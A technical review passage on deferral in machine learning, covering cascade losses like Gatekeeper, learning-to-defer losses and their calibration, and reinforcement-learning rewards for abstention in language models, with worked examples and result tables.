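| Classes | α = 0.1, η = 0.7 | α = 0.1, η = 0.9 | α = 0.5, η = 0.7 | α = 0.5, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.93 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.73 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
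| 256,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The same α can therefore make a model overconfident with two classes and severely underconfident with many. The value of 0.73 for ten classes is close to η only by coincidence, since the same setting gives an answer with η = 0.9 a confidence above 0.99.

The last row shows that, at α = 0.5, a model at the minimum of the loss would give its best token a probability of only 0.21 where that token is right 70% of the time, and would spread the other 0.79 over the vocabulary. If it sampled from these probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, it would produce an essentially random token about four times in five at such a position. To avoid this, it would always have to choose the most probable token.

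### Why the model does not learn to be wrong

The calculation so far held the predicted class fixed. If the predicted class can also vary, the loss can approach its minimum of zero for a model that is wrong on every example, as it does for one that is always right and always certain. This happens when the wrong model's output is almost uniform, with a tiny excess on a wrong class. The first term is then zero because there are no right examples, and the second term is close to zero.

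Predicting the wrong class can even give a lower expected loss on an ordinary question. Suppose there are two classes, one of which is right 90% of the time, and the model uses the best q for whichever class it predicts. The expected losses are as follows.

| α | Predicting the likelier class | Predicting the other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.037 |

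At α = 0.1, the prediction that is wrong nine times in ten has less than a fifth of the loss of the one that is right nine times in ten. Cross-entropy does not have this defect because it is strictly proper, so its expected loss is lowest at the true probabilities, which are higher for the more likely class.

Training does not move directly toward this minimum, because gradient descent adjusts the model's weights according to how very small changes affect the loss. Such a change almost never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the split into right and wrong examples behaves as a constant and contributes nothing to the gradient. On an example the model gets right, the gradient comes only from the cross-entropy term, and lowering that term makes the correct class more probable. If the model starts out reasonably accurate, the gradient therefore does not directly push its right answers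 toward wrong ones.

Accuracy can still fall indirectly. The model uses the same weights for every example, so flattening its output on examples it gets wrong also affects similar examples it gets right, and a low α makes this flattening dominate. If an answer changes from right to wrong, the second term of the loss then applies to it. That term does not favour the correct class, so the model can recover the right answer only through what it learns from other examples. The same is true of questions it got wrong from the start.

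This account fits the image experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, who found that the small model's accuracy generally fell as α approached zero and concluded that it in effect unlearned the difficult questions in favour of the easier ones. This may be an acceptable trade in a cascade, where the larger model takes over the difficult questions, but it is a poor one if the small model sometimes has to work alone.

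The ceiling on the second term also slows the correction of errors made with near certainty, which no threshold will catch. With two classes, the gradient of the divergence with respect to the model's raw score is q(1 − q) · logit(q). This is 0.22 for an error at confidence 0.8 but only 0.05 at 0.99, where the cross-entropy gradient would be 0.99.

### The experiments with Gemma

Rabanser and colleagues tested the loss on language models by having a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters defer to one with 7 billion. The questions came from the easy and challenge parts of ARC, from MMLU, and from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They fine-tuned the small model with different values of α and compared it with the same model without Gatekeeper, using entropy as the deferral signal for both. They also compared Gatekeeper with a deferral rule that Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2024,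 which learns from quantiles of the token log-probabilities and leaves the small model unchanged.

Two other baselines changed only the prompt. One told the model to respond with low confidence when uncertain, and the other told it to respond with "N" when uncertain. Neither reliably helped. The model often remained overconfident and failed to write "N" on questions it got wrong.

The researchers used two main scores for deferral. The overlap score s_o compares the distribution of the signal on right answers with its distribution on wrong ones. It is 0 if the two are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. The deferral score s_d compares the whole cascade with two reference points. As the share r of deferred questions rises from 0 to 1, the cascade's accuracy traces a curve from the small model's accuracy to the large model's. Deferring at random gives a straight line between the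 two. An ideal rule defers only the small model's errors until there are none left, so its curve rises faster and then stays flat. The score is

s_d = (area between the actual curve and the random line) / (area between the ideal curve and the random line).

Random deferral scores 0 and ideal deferral scores 1.

For the ideal curve, Rabanser and colleagues assume that the larger model never fails where the small one succeeds. Suppose also that the larger model's success on the small model's errors is unrelated to the small model's confidence. The cascade's accuracy then rises in proportion to the share of those errors it has passed on, and the score reduces to

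s_d = 2 · AUROC − 1.

So s_d mainly measures discrimination and, like AUROC, is unaffected by calibration. It also adjusts for the small model's accuracy, so it can rise while the small model becomes less accurate.

The February 2025 version of the paper reported deferral scores 7 times as high as the untuned model's on the easy part of ARC and 10 times as high on the challenge part. The improvement is real, but the ratios are this large because the baseline was very weak. If a score cannot exceed 1, a tenfold gain is possible only from 0.1 or less, which corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.55, so the untuned 2-billion-parameter model's entropy must have been almost useless for finding errors on those questions. A model whose token probabilities already separate correct answers from wrong ones well has much less to gain.

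As with images, lower values of α improved deferral but reduced the small model's raw accuracy. The same happened with PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. When PaliGemma wrote captions, Gatekeeper also strengthened the correlation between the model's confidence and the caption's factual accuracy. The prompting baselines failed completely there because PaliGemma did not return valid outputs once the prompt changed.

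Rabanser and colleagues report accuracy, s_o, s_d and AUROC, but not ECE. Computing ECE for the language models would have required an extra step, because average negative entropy runs from −log C to 0 and is not a probability. For the image classifiers, they could have computed it directly from the top probabilities. The experiments support the claim that Gatekeeper separates right answers from wrong ones, but they don't show whether answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

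The June 2025 version lists four limitations:

- Only the small model is fine-tuned, so any gains from adapting both models together are missed.
- The token-by-token loss is too strict, because it treats a valid rewording as an error.
- The language and vision-language tests each used a single architecture per task.
- Another model, Gemini, graded the captions for factual accuracy and may have graded some of them wrongly.

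The second of these may be the most serious for long answers. If a model writes "twelve" where the reference has "12", the loss flattens its output distribution at that token, although the answer is not in doubt.

### Gatekeeper on corrupted images

A later test used image classifiers instead of language models. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) trained a small convolutional network with Gatekeeper and deferred images to a larger network, ResNet-18, whenever the small network's confidence was below 0.7. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The results on clean images follow.

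| Small network | CIFAR-10 cascade accuracy | CIFAR-10 s_d | CIFAR-100 cascade accuracy | CIFAR-100 s_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, α = 0.1 | 0.584 | 0.861 | 0.687 | 0.986 |
| Gatekeeper, α = 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.743 | 0.729 | 0.748 |
| Gatekeeper, α = 0.9 | 0.922 | 0.686 | 0.744 | 0.667 |
| Untuned, working alone | 0.752 | 0.674 | 0.357 | 0.496 |

The large network alone reached an accuracy of 0.941 on CIFAR-10 and 0.771 on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, the setting with the best deferral score had the worst cascade accuracy.

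On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, the cascade was less accurate than the untuned small network alone. Routing that is better than random cannot make a cascade less accurate than its weaker member, so fine-tuning almost certainly reduced the small network's accuracy, from 75.2% to 58.4% or less. The threshold should have protected the cascade's accuracy. By the formula above, a ten-class model at the minimum of the loss for α = 0.1 gives a confidence of 0.7 only to answers with a 95% chance of being right, and it would have deferred nearly everything else to a network that is 94% accurate. The trained network was evidently far from that minimum. Mitra and colleagues do not explain the result, and they report neither the small network's own accuracy nor its deferral rate at each α.

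Mitra and colleagues chose α = 0.9 for the remaining tests. That setting raised the deferral score only slightly on CIFAR-10, from 0.674 to 0.686, but raised it from 0.496 to 0.667 on CIFAR-100. The comparison lacks a cascade with an untuned small network in front, so it is unclear how much of the 92.2% accuracy is due to Gatekeeper. The tenfold energy saving they report on CIFAR-100 also doesn't fit the routing, since the cascade sent 79% of the clean images to the large network.

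Mitra and colleagues then degraded the images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts at five levels of severity, leaving the models and the threshold unchanged. Noise did the most damage. On CIFAR-10, it lowered cascade accuracy from 0.922 to between 0.58 and 0.38, and the deferral score fell to about 0.35. At the mildest level, the large network was still 84% accurate, against 67% for the small one, so deferring could still have raised accuracy, but the small network's confidence no longer identified which images to defer. They estimate that poor routing lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

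On CIFAR-100 with the heaviest noise, the small network and the larger one it defers to each classified fewer than one image in ten correctly, so no deferral rule could have helped much.

On sequences of 30 gradually degraded frames, the cascade failed in a way that would be harder to notice. Its predictions changed less often from frame to frame, which looks like stability, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.922 to between 0.80 and 0.85. It also deferred on only 34–39% of images instead of about half. The small network had become less accurate without becoming less confident, which a fixed threshold cannot detect. An operator who monitored only the deferral rate would have seen a system that was cheaper to run and appeared to need the larger model less often.

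## Losses that learn when an expert should answer

Gatekeeper's deferral rule does not depend on how likely the larger model is to do better. Learning to defer, a framework that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, trains a system on examples that each contain an input, its correct label and an expert's answer. The expert can be a person or another model. The system learns both to answer and to recognise when the expert should answer instead.

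In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proposed the loss that most later work builds on. It is consistent, so minimising it leads to the best possible deferral decisions, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. But the trained model's estimates of the expert's accuracy are often badly calibrated and can exceed 1.

### Deferral as one more class

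Suppose an error has a loss of 1, whether the model or the expert makes it, and asking the expert adds no further loss. If the expert is right with probability a on a given input, deferring has an expected loss of c = 1 − a. By Chow's rule, the model should defer when a is higher than η, the probability that its own best answer is right.

One approach is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict whether the expert is right, and compare their confidences. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple for the whole task. In their example, the data fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. Training the classifier alone fits it to both groups, and it will probably fit neither well. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, the expert can handle the larger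 group and the classifier can learn a line that works well for the other.

Their loss treats deferral as an extra class. For K classes, the network produces K + 1 scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Let q(k) be the probability on class k and d the probability on deferral. If y is the correct class, the loss is

−log q(y) when the expert was wrong

−log q(y) − log d when the expert was right.

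For a given input, let η(k) be the true probability of class k. The expected loss is then

−Σₖ η(k) · log q(k) − a · log d.

The weights η(k) and a add up to 1 + a. Dividing them by 1 + a gives a probability distribution, and the expression becomes the expected log score for that distribution, multiplied by a constant. The log score is strictly proper, so the minimum is at

q(k) = η(k) / (1 + a) and d = a / (1 + a).

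Suppose there are two classes with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The best output is 0.39 and 0.17 for the classes and 0.44 for deferral. Deferral has the highest probability, and deferring is correct because 0.8 is more than 0.7. These outputs are the class probabilities and the expert's accuracy, a, each divided by 1 + a. The division never changes their order, which is why the loss is consistent.

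The formula a = d / (1 − d) recovers the expert's accuracy, which is 0.8 in the example. Since a cannot exceed 1, d should never exceed one half, but the softmax does not enforce this limit. If the network outputs d = 0.6, the formula gives an accuracy of 1.5.

The limit is easy to exceed when the expert is very good. With two equally likely classes and an expert who is always right, the best output gives each class 1/4 and deferral only 1/2, even though the classifier can do no better than guess. Small errors in d also affect the estimated accuracy most at this point, because the slope of d / (1 − d) rises from 1 at d = 0 to 4 at d = 1/2. If d is 0.55 instead of 0.50, the estimated accuracy is 1.22 instead of 1.

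When d is above one half, no class can have a higher probability, so the model defers whatever the exact value of d. The impossible estimates therefore don't change the decision. They do matter to anyone who uses them, such as a hospital judging how far to trust the doctor's answer on a deferred case. They also matter when asking the expert costs money, because the decision then depends on how much better the expert is than the model.

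### A yes-or-no loss for the expert

Verma and Nalisnick (2022) were the first to study these estimates, in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten classes and 20% of the time on the others. On the test images, 39.4% of the estimates of the expert's accuracy were above 1. After they rounded these down to 1, the ECE was 7.58%.

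These two figures are not quite consistent. The expert is right at most about 75% of the time, so setting 39.4% of the estimates to 1 should by itself produce an ECE of nearly 10%. The figures may come from different training runs, but either one shows that the estimates substantially overstate the expert's accuracy.

Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class and one for whether the expert is right. They trained the expert's classifier with the log score on whether the expert was right, so its best output is a itself, and the output always lies between 0 and 1. They proved that this one-vs-all loss is also consistent, and that other strictly proper losses can replace the log score. A drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

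In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, the one-vs-all loss had an ECE of 3.01%. In another experiment, the simulated expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three. The ECE was 1.68% for the one-vs-all loss and 3.32% for the softmax loss with the d / (1 − d) correction. Without the correction, using d as the expert's accuracy, the softmax loss had an ECE of 37.15%. Better training would hardly have helped, because even at the minimum of the softmax loss, d is only 0.5 where the expert is always right, which gives an ECE of about 35%.

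The difference was larger on a dataset of 10,015 skin lesion images. The simulated expert, a network that also received patient data such as age, was right 74% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick compared the distributions of the expert's predicted and true error rates, using a distance that is 0 when the two are identical. The distance was 26.7 for the softmax loss and 8.0 for the one-vs-all loss.

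Accuracy changed much less. On skin lesions, galaxy images and offensive tweets, the one-vs-all systems were about as accurate as the softmax systems or somewhat more accurate. This fits the theory, since minimizing either loss leads to the same decisions. The losses differ in how easily a trained network misestimates the probability that the expert is correct.

### Symmetry as the cause

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) showed in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that the softmax is not the cause of these results, which had seemed to count against it. They started from a general method for building deferral losses, which takes any loss that is consistent for ordinary classification, applies it to the correct class, and applies it again to the deferral class whenever the expert is right. Using cross-entropy in this method gives Mozannar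 and Sontag's loss.

Cao and colleagues proved that if the classification loss is symmetric, meaning that renumbering the classes makes no difference, the estimate of the expert's accuracy has no upper bound. The only way to keep it from exceeding 1 is to patch the invalid values, for example by rounding them down. This is because the true quantities are not symmetric. The class probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert's accuracy, a, can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of those probabilities. A symmetric loss can fit these quantities only after they are all divided by 1 + a.

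Yes-or-no classifiers have the same problem if the loss is symmetric. In the standard version, every example counts once against deferral, because deferral is not its correct class, and also counts once in favour if the expert is right. The weights are a in favour and 1 against, so the best output is again a / (1 + a). Verma and Nalisnick's loss omits the count against deferral when the expert is right, which leaves weights of a in favour and 1 − a against, so the best output is a.

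Cao and colleagues then built an asymmetric softmax. The class probabilities come from an ordinary softmax over the K classes alone. If s(k) is the exponential of the score for class k and s(⊥) that of the deferral score, the estimate of the expert's accuracy is

s(⊥) / (s(⊥) + Σₖ s(k) − maxₖ s(k)).

The loss is cross-entropy on the classes plus the log score on whether the expert is right. Subtracting the largest class term makes the expert's estimated accuracy exceed the highest class probability exactly when the deferral score is the highest, which keeps the decision simple. In the earlier example, the class scores s(k) can be 0.7 and 0.3. An expert accuracy of 0.8 then requires s(⊥) = 1.2, since 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. This is above 0.7, so the model defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, s(⊥) would be 0.45 and the model would answer.

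The researchers tested the losses on CIFAR-100 with simulated experts who knew some of the classes and guessed on the rest. The table gives the results for experts who knew 60 of the 100 classes. Error is the error rate of the whole system, and ECE measures the calibration of the estimates of the expert's accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Loss | Expert's accuracy on known classes | Error | Coverage | ECE |
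|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 94 | 18.7 | 40.3 | 11.1 |
| One-vs-all | 94 | 19.6 | 70.4 | 7.3 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 94 | 19.3 | 84.7 | 6.0 |
| Original softmax | 75 | 24.1 | 60.3 | 18.7 |
| One-vs-all | 75 | 22.8 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 75 | 22.5 | 92.6 | 5.6 |

With the better expert, the system trained with the original softmax loss has the lowest error rate of the three and defers about 60% of the images. The asymmetric system's error rate is 0.6 percentage points higher, but it defers only 15%. Cao and colleagues count high coverage as a merit, but none of these losses penalizes deferring. If each call to the expert counts as more than about 0.014 errors, the asymmetric system is better overall.

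On ImageNet-16H, which has answers from real people, the asymmetric softmax reduced the ECE from 22.9% to 8.1% and the error from 15.1% to 12.6%. The improvements were smaller on a hate-speech dataset, where the ECE fell from 3.95% to 1.53% and the error from 8.7% to 8.1%.

### When asking the expert has a price

Doctors charge for their time and large models use more computing power, so deferral usually has a fixed cost c₀ even when the expert is right. The total expected cost of deferring is then c = 1 − a + c₀, and the model should defer only when a − η exceeds c₀. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) found that existing losses work poorly in this case.

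Adding c₀ to the softmax loss introduces a term that rewards probability on every class, including the wrong ones. Suppose there are 100 classes, the correct one is known with certainty, the expert is sure to be wrong, and c₀ = 0.1. The best output then gives the correct class a probability of only 0.10 and every other class 0.009. With c₀ = 0, the correct class would get 1. With K classes, the gap in probability between the correct class and any other is 1 / (1 + K·c₀), which shrinks as K grows. If each of 256,000 tokens in a language model's vocabulary were a class, the gap at c₀ = 0.1 would be about 0.00004.

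The correct class still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent. But consistency is a guarantee for unlimited data, and a network trained on a finite set easily confuses classes whose targets are so close. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100 and saw its accuracy fall as c₀ rose, even on the training images. The one-vs-all loss had the same weakness when they extended it to include c₀. Mozannar and Sontag's original version avoids the extra term only on examples the expert gets right.

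Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two remedies, which they call post-hoc estimators because they add the deferral cost c₀ after the classifier has learned its task. One, threshold correction, trains with c₀ = 0 and accounts for the actual cost only in the final comparison. Its loss is cross-entropy for the classes plus the yes-or-no log score for the expert. If the resulting estimates are η = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the system defers at c₀ = 0.05 and answers at c₀ = 0.15, without retraining.

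Threshold correction needs more accurate probabilities than deferral without a penalty does. Without a penalty, the decision depends only on which of a and η is larger, so dividing both by the same positive number doesn't change it. When deferral carries a penalty, the size of the difference also affects the decision. The researchers proved that the extra loss per question, compared with the best possible rule, is at most a constant times the average error in the class probabilities plus twice the average error in the expert's estimated error rate.

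Their other remedy freezes the classifier and trains only a deferral score r, using the loss

(model's cost) · φ(r) + (expert's cost) · φ(−r),

where φ is a decreasing function such as log(1 + e⁻ʳ). The model's cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the expert's cost is its error plus c₀. At the minimum, r corresponds to a probability equal to the model's expected cost divided by the sum of the two expected costs, and the system defers when this is above one half. Expected costs of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.6, but so do 0.03 and 0.02. The score therefore identifies the cheaper option without estimating how reliable either one is.

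In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with an expert who knew only some classes, both remedies beat the earlier losses at most deferral rates. The gains were largest when the systems deferred few images. At those rates, the softmax and one-vs-all systems did much worse than a classifier that never deferred. Threshold correction did slightly better than training a separate score on these datasets, but the separate score did better on artificial data with a linear classifier, which could not estimate the class probabilities well.

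### Several experts

With several experts, the system must also choose whom to ask. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extends both the softmax and the one-vs-all loss to this case. In the softmax version, each expert j has its own deferral class with probability d(j), and the expert's estimated accuracy is d(j) divided by 1 minus the sum of all the deferral probabilities. An error in one expert's deferral probability therefore affects the estimates for the others. If two experts have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.5, their ideal deferral probabilities are 0.35 and 0.22. Moving 0.05 of probability from the label classes to the first expert changes the estimated accuracies to 1.03 and 0.56, although the second expert's deferral probability has not changed. The one-vs-all version estimates each expert's accuracy independently.

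A long list of experts also causes problems during training. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) analyses these problems for each loss. The original softmax loss gives an example that five experts answered correctly six times the weight of one that no expert answered correctly. Rewarding only the highest-scoring correct expert, as Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026, removes this imbalance but lowers the scores of the other correct experts. In a simulation of this approach, a rare specialist was never chosen for questions that other experts could also answer. With the asymmetric softmax, errors in the expert estimates leak into the training of the classifier.

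Montreuil and colleagues' own loss uses cross-entropy for the classes and a separate yes-or-no log score for each expert. With a single expert and equal weights, it is the same as the loss Narasimhan and colleagues used for threshold correction. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. A classifier trained without experts reached about 0.91.

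| Loss | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier alone, 8 experts | Classifier alone, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate losses | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.909 | 0.908 |
| One-vs-all | 0.901 | 0.880 | 0.875 | 0.844 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.860 | 0.783 | 0.831 | 0.680 |
| Original softmax | 0.815 | 0.712 | 0.902 | 0.872 |

The asymmetric softmax did best with one expert in Cao and colleagues' tests, but it damages the classifier most as the number of experts grows. The differences nearly disappear in a more realistic test with answers from 20 human annotators per image, where the four systems' accuracies ranged from 0.953 to 0.962.

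Montreuil and colleagues prove that, with a single expert and equal weights, imperfect deferral and classification raise the error rate by at most √2 times the square root of the excess log loss, which is the loss above its minimum. An excess of 0.005 guarantees at most 10 extra errors per 100 questions. The excess is zero only when the estimated probabilities equal the true ones for every input. A low ECE gives no such guarantee, because a model can have a low ECE by always reporting the expert's average accuracy.

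### Deferring part of a text

All these losses assume a fixed list of classes and a single decision per input. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) lets a model hand only part of its output to an expert. In the token-level version, the system decides before each token whether the model or the expert should write it, and the model then continues from the expert's token. In the one-time version, the expert takes over at some point and finishes the text. The token-level loss has the same form as the separate deferral score of Narasimhan and colleagues, applied at every position. Rayan and Tewari proved that this loss is consistent when the model is fixed.

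They tested both versions on news summaries of up to 20 tokens, with T5-small deferring to T5-base, both small by current standards. They counted a token as correct if it appeared anywhere in the reference summary. They plotted the loss in summary quality against the number of deferred tokens and measured how much each method reduced the area under the curve relative to random deferral. The learned token-level rule reduced it by 7.6%, a threshold on token probability by 5.5%, and a threshold on entropy by 5.1%. An ideal rule would have reduced it by 15.5%. Deferring whole summaries was no better than random deferral with any method they tried, so most of the gain came from deferring single tokens and a smaller part from the learned loss.

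The one-time version reduced the area by 2.4%, but this could be chance, since the standard deviation was 4 points over five runs of 100 articles. The evaluation measured word overlap with the reference summaries, not calibration.

### Density-ratio losses

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues proposed another way to train a deferral score for a fixed model and a fixed expert in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (May 2026). Their method uses two reweighted versions of the data, one favouring questions the model handles well and the other favouring questions the expert handles well. The system defers when a question is sufficiently more typical of the expert's version. The developer can learn the ratio of the two densities with a proper loss for yes-or-no events. Each training example counts as a "model" case with weight exp(−model's loss/γ) and as an "expert" case with weight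 exp(−expert's loss/γ), where γ is a temperature the developer chooses.

With right-or-wrong losses and γ close to zero, right answers have weight 1 and wrong ones weight 0, so the learned probability is η / (η + a). Deferring when this probability is below one half is optimal if there is no penalty for asking the expert. If there is a penalty c₀, the probability alone doesn't determine whether to defer. A question with η = 0.6 and a = 0.9 has the same learned probability, 0.4, as one with η = 0.2 and a = 0.3, but at c₀ = 0.2 only the first is worth deferring. Soen and colleagues proved that the method can still be consistent for right-or-wrong losses if the model and the expert have different temperatures, chosen to suit c₀. For other losses, their general bound has an extra gap that does not always vanish.

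Their experiments used equal temperatures and gave mixed results. On clean images, the new losses did about as well as existing methods. On data with wrong labels, rare classes or specialised experts, they usually ranked first or second. A simpler method, which predicts the difference between the expert's and the model's correctness, beat the new losses in two of these settings but failed badly in a third.

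### Tests on language models

Nearly all the evidence here comes from image classifiers, often with simulated experts. The hate-speech tests involve text, but Verma and Nalisnick's version used a small convolutional network on word vectors. Rayan and Tewari's summarization tests are the closest to how language models are used now, but their models are far smaller than today's chatbots.

Some newer work involves large language models. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a framework for extractive question answering, in which the answer is a passage from a given text. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that share their work with overloaded human experts. Its system learns how accurate each option is from delayed feedback on only some of the questions. The paper evaluates the system by its extra cost compared with the best policy,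 not by calibration error.

Free text has no fixed list of classes, so the joint softmax and one-vs-all losses do not carry over directly. Training a separate deferral score does not require such a list, only grades for the model's and the expert's answers to each training question. However, the score would have to be retrained when the model or the expert changed. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that keeps learning as experts come and go, using feedback only on the option it chose. The method's guarantees hold for linear models, which are much simpler than a language model.

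## Rewarding abstention at a fixed threshold

A developer can use reinforcement learning to teach a language model when to write "I don't know", instead of training a separate deferral score. The model writes several responses to each training question, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. In the usual design, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer incurs a penalty of λ.

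### The threshold implied by the penalty

If the answer is right with probability η, answering has an expected reward of

η − λ(1 − η) = (1 + λ)η − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays exactly when η > λ/(1 + λ). Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen threshold t and solving gives

λ = t / (1 − t).

A threshold of 0.8 requires a penalty of 4, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. The reward equals 1 − S_c/c, so it is the threshold cost S_c on another scale.

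The most common choice is λ = 1, which fixes t at 0.5. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. It also tested rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention r and a wrong answer −1, answering has the higher expected reward when 2η − 1 > r, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. The table shows the results, in percentages, for the Llama model when it could consult retrieved documents.

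| Training reward | Implied t | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 52.9 |
| Abstention −1 | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 60.4 |
| Abstention −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 68.2 |
| Abstention 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 74.5 |
| Abstention 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 76.2 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, because the model trained with it has the largest share of right answers minus wrong ones (37.2 points). But this score is the same as the +1, 0, −1 reward, so it favours the model trained on that reward. If each abstention counts as 0.5, the model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2. The best reward depends on how much an error harms the user.

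The learned threshold also did not carry over to every dataset. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, the Llama model trained with an abstention reward of 0 and tested without retrieval got 8.2% of questions right and 16.0% wrong. It was right on about a third of the questions it answered, well below the 50% implied by that reward.

### What happens to calibration

As with any loss that sets a single threshold, the best action depends only on whether the probability of being right is above or below t. At λ = 1, the best action is the same for an answer that is 51% likely to be right as for one that is 99% likely. The model does not need to produce a confidence, and how often it abstains on a given question is a poor substitute for one, because the best policy either always abstains on it or never does.

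One calibration property still holds. If a model follows the rule exactly, it answers only when η is above t, so its accuracy on the questions it answers is at least t. We can infer little from this accuracy about how likely each answer is to be right. An accuracy of 75% could mean that every answer has a 75% chance of being right, or that half have a 51% chance and half a 99% chance.

A user with a different threshold needs a different model, or one that takes the threshold as an input. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each penalty. On difficult competition mathematics, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut the wrong answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost zero to 34%. They then trained a single model with a randomly chosen penalty stated in each prompt, but its abstention rate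 varied by only 8 percentage points across the same penalties.

### Collapse to abstaining on everything

In a test by Mohamadi and colleagues on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 produced a model that never answered. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even when the model knows many of the answers.

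Let a be the probability that the model answers, and let v be the internal score that determines it, so that a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). A small change in v changes a at the rate a(1 − a), so the effect of v on the expected reward is

a(1 − a) · [(1 + λ)η − λ].

Training usually also includes an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should prevent drastic changes. The usual anchor's pull on v contains the same factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. As the model stops answering, the reward for answering well and the pull back toward the original model therefore both weaken.

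Collapse requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose reward on average, which happens when average accuracy is below t. Abstention must be an action the model chooses during training. The questions must share part of the mechanism that sets v, so that learning to abstain on hard questions also lowers a on easy ones. As the model collapses, average reward rises from a negative value toward zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

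Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tracked 500 questions that the model answered correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs, while forced accuracy stayed at 94–97%. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10 but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

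The training algorithm can also change the threshold. Many of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question and normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. The answer's normalized reward is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When only one response in a group answers, the effective penalty is therefore 1 and the effective threshold is 0.5.

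This distortion does not affect TruthRL because its penalty is already 1. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL also avoided collapse because its training questions were easy enough, with the help of retrieved documents, that answering had a higher average reward than abstaining.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. Their results fit the condition on average accuracy. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite-2B answered 46.8% of questions correctly and Qwen-4B answered 67.5%.

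| Abstention reward | Implied t | Granite right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

Average accuracy was below the threshold only for Granite at rewards of 0 and 0.3, the two runs in which it came to abstain on everything. A weaker model should abstain more, but this was too much. At a reward of 0, Granite was right on 71% of the questions it answered, so answering those questions would still have scored better than abstaining at t = 0.65. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

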